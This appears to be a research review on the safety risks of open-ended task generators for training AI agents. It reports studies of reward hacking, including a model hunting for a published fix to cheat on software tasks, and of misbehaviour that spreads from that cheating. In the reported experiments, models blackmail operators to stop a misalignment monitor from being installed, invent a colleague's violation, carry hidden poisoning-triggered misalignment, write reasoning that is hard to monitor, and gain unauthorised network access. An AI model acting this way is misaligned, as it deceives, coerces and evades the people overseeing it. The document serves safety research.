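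They also propose a benchmark for "selective discovery", which means finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. It would use MAP-Elites, a search that divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best one in each. Given lists of desirable and undesirable niches, the search would have to find a high-scoring solution for every desirable niche without ever finding one for an undesirable niche. The designer could influence the search only by choosing which existing solutions it should vary. In a simpler version, the goal is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall.

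The benchmark is difficult because the search must avoid bad candidates before running them, which is much harder when candidates are programs than when they are short lists of numbers.

The experiments comparing encodings for DiCode and Absolute Zero measured the agents' performance, not their safety. Similar comparisons could answer Ecoffet and colleagues' question if researchers also audited the trained agents for misbehaviour. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues were still calling for safety benchmarks designed for open-ended systems in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026).

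### Does novelty make a system more dangerous?

Sheth and colleagues argue that the danger comes from open-endedness itself. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which a system produces a series of artifacts for an observer. For a task generator, each artifact is a new task. Let M_t be the observer's predictive model after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and let h(A) be the harm that artifact A does, which is zero or more. The estimated risk of a future artifact A_t′ is

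R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t],

the average harm the observer expects, given what the observer knows at time t. The artifact is acceptably safe if this is no higher than a chosen threshold, ε.

A safety certificate can then fail over time. This happens if there are times t < t′ < t* with

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

If a task generator keeps changing what it proposes, a designer who finds this month's tasks safe can't assume that next year's will be safe too.

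#### From novelty to unpredictability

The argument's next step is that novelty makes a system unpredictable. An observer who stops learning will predict some later artifacts less well on average, and Sheth and colleagues take the larger error to mean that the observer gave those artifacts a lower probability.

This is true of a single outcome but not always of an average. Suppose the error is −ln P, where P is the probability the observer gave to what happened. If P is always 0.5, the average error is 0.69. If P is 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time, the average error rises to 0.93, even though the average probability also rises, to 0.89. The claim still holds if "unpredictable" means a larger average error, but then it only restates the definition of novelty.

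The claim is also about an observer who has stopped learning, whereas learnability requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't understand it, so they consider understandable output a minimum requirement for both usefulness and safety. This is a reasonable goal, but an observer can get better at predicting tasks and still be bad at it, and a reviewer may have to approve thousands of tasks before learning to predict them well.

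#### From unpredictability to harm

A generator's tasks may be unpredictable without being harmful, because the definition of novelty doesn't include the harm function h. Enhanced POET can generate landscapes that nobody foresaw, and none of them will hurt anyone. A generator that wrote the same phishing task every day would be completely predictable but more harmful. Sheth and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that their formula for failures of alignment with human values can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

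Unpredictability adds risk only if some of the possible surprises are harmful. Suppose an observer knows that the next task will be one of ten, all with a harm of 0, so the risk is 0. Later, the observer knows only that it will be one of 1,000 equally likely tasks. The risk is still 0 if all 1,000 are harmless obstacle courses, but it rises to 0.005 if five of them have a harm of 1 and the rest have a harm of 0.

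The encoding determines which tasks a generator can produce. If all of them are harmless, designers can accept a very unpredictable generator. With a general-purpose language, designers can't be sure that every possible task is harmless, so being unable to predict the next one matters much more.

#### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues propose that an open-ended system faces a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their main example is OpenClaw, a software agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities.

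The example shows a system that grew faster than anyone secured it. It doesn't show that the three goals must conflict, so "necessarily" seems too strong. A team with a fixed number of reviewers does face this trade-off, because every new kind of task takes time to check, but a better automatic checker could let a team review more tasks, and more varied ones, without lowering its standards.

One remedy they propose is a complexity budget, which limits how much each artifact can differ from the one before so that reviewers can keep up. POET already works a little like this. Each mutation changes the maximum stump height by 0.2, so a course that starts at 0.4 needs at least 23 mutations to reach the limit of 5.0.

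A budget is harder to define for programs, because deleting one minus sign can reverse a reward, while changing a thousand lines might only rename variables. Stooke and colleagues' measure for XLand is a better model because it is based on how often two goals give different rewards. To apply it to Python, a designer would have to run both programs on a sample of attempts and compare the results, and the sample might miss the one situation in which they differ.

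### What gets past the filters

Even a good filter lets some faults through when there are enough tasks. Agents could cheat in 16% of the audited terminal tasks. At that rate, they could cheat in 7,200 of 45,000 generated environments, and a filter that caught 95% of those would still miss 360.

Filters can also improve a great deal. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the developers of the language model MiMo dealt with cheating on software-repair tasks, in which the model sometimes looked for a finished repair instead of working one out. In one case, MiMo planned to look for a more recent fix to the testing tool pytest, then installed a published version and read its source code.

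The developers had a separate agent attack the environments to look for leaks, tightened the restrictions based on what it found, and repeated this until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is the strongest objection to the third premise, at least for cheating. But the process could rule out only exploits the agent was able to find, and a model that improves during training may find others. The process also doesn't look for tasks whose honest solution is harmful.

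The MiMo developers could tell what the model intended partly because it wrote its intentions down. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such evidence may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors who rely on written reasoning may therefore miss more cheating in newer models. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead.

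### Whether bad habits carry over

Agents do carry habits from training into similar work. In *Avalon-M1*, groups of agents trained with a shared reward, and the proportion of groups in which an agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. By the end, it was between 64% and 87% on benchmarks outside the training set. But this habit was a good one, and the new tasks resembled the old ones. The fourth premise makes the stronger claim that a bad habit from one kind of task can lead to misbehaviour in quite different situations.

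#### From cheating to blackmail

Jose and Stastny tested this directly, following an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. After training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the flawed programming problems, they put it in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model learned that its operators might soon install a monitor that could detect misaligned AI, and it had information it could use for blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by inventing a violation by a human colleague. An automated auditor tested for other kinds of misconduct.

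Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the same problems with the loopholes closed, and those models misbehaved less. The subject matter hardly changed between the two versions, which suggests that the faults in the environment caused the rise in misbehaviour.

They also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it misbehaved only about as much as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the misbehaviour had spread because the model associated cheating with being bad. But another team that repeated the original experiment found no measurable benefit from this remedy.

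Training the model to approve of cheating backfired. Jose and Stastny first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. A designer who asked the model about its attitudes before it learned to cheat would have got a misleading answer.

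#### A few bad tasks among many good ones

Every problem in these experiments had incorrect tests, and the prompt pointed to the loopholes. A large generated collection would more likely have a few bad tasks among many good ones.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this kind of dilution with examples instead of environments. They trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes, of which four-fifths were ordinary and the rest were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. Its answers were also fine when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

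Training on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations gave a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But with 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Training a model on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the misalignment.

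If the same happens with generated tasks, an agent could pass the usual safety tests and misbehave only in situations that resemble the few bad tasks it trained on. A designer who doesn't know which tasks were bad wouldn't know which situations to test. But GPT-4o imitated bad examples that someone else had written, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from its own attempts. In tests where Dubiński and colleagues told the model that the bad behaviour was acceptable, the hidden misbehaviour was generally lower when the model trained on its own answers, though it didn't disappear.

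#### Evidence that the effects fade

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests of conversation and agent work.

This is good evidence that not all bad training material has lasting effects. It is weaker evidence about flawed environments, because training on text about bad behaviour is different from being rewarded for it. OpenAI's bad documents also came before the reasoning training, whereas a flawed environment would usually be part of that later stage, with less training afterwards to undo its effects.

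Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas mainly because of a gap in their safety training. Most of that training consisted of conversations without tools, so in unfamiliar situations with tools, the models fell back on patterns from the text they had first learned from, including science fiction about AI. The researchers had also considered whether the models picked up the tendency from the rest of their training, as the fourth premise would predict.

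Part of their evidence was that the models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but they tested this in environments designed to teach harmlessness. The result doesn't show what happens in environments with faulty rewards, and they say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of models learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

#### Good behaviour also carries over unevenly

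Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour that closely resembled their tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. Training the model to advise users who faced dilemmas of their own worked as well as the larger set, with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also led to better results on a broader audit, where the examples that resembled the tests had brought no improvement.

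Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The two accounts are compatible, because a problem that researchers can already measure should be easier to fix than a model's character as a whole.

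The fourth premise has good support for cheating under conditions chosen to bring out the effect. It is plausible that the premise also holds when faulty tasks are a small share of a large and varied collection, but these experiments did not test that. They also did not compare a narrow encoding with a wide one. The results on the patched problems suggest that an agent becomes less safe because its rewards are faulty, and that a wider encoding makes this worse only if it leads to more faulty rewards or makes them harder to find.

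### How wider variety could help

More varied tasks can also make agents safer. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to environments that taught harmlessness through simple conversations. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the model never needed the tools, but it still improved faster on the fictional dilemmas, by a small but significant margin.

The variety in this experiment was in the safety training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that companies are rapidly adding new kinds of environment to teach skills, and that standard safety training may not generalise as well as it used to. A generator that produces thousands of new software tasks could widen the gap between skills training and safety training if the safety tasks stayed the same. It could also help close that gap if the designer used it to write safety tasks for the same new settings.

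Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in a model by generating many kinds of attack, but they argue that the same methods can also produce failures outside the conditions anyone has tested. Both points can be true, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether developers use the failures they find to improve the next round of training.

Simulation also keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the outside world, but only if it is sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were undergoing a security evaluation without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. These weren't generated training tasks, but a generated program that needs a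 network connection could fail in the same way. Even a perfect seal protects the outside world only during training, because the agent keeps its habits afterwards.

People can also read code, unlike learned world models and some other encodings. If an audit finds that an agent has a bad habit, its developers can therefore search the environment programs for a reward that might have taught it, fix that reward and train again. They can do this only if they kept the programs and a record of which ones the agent trained on.
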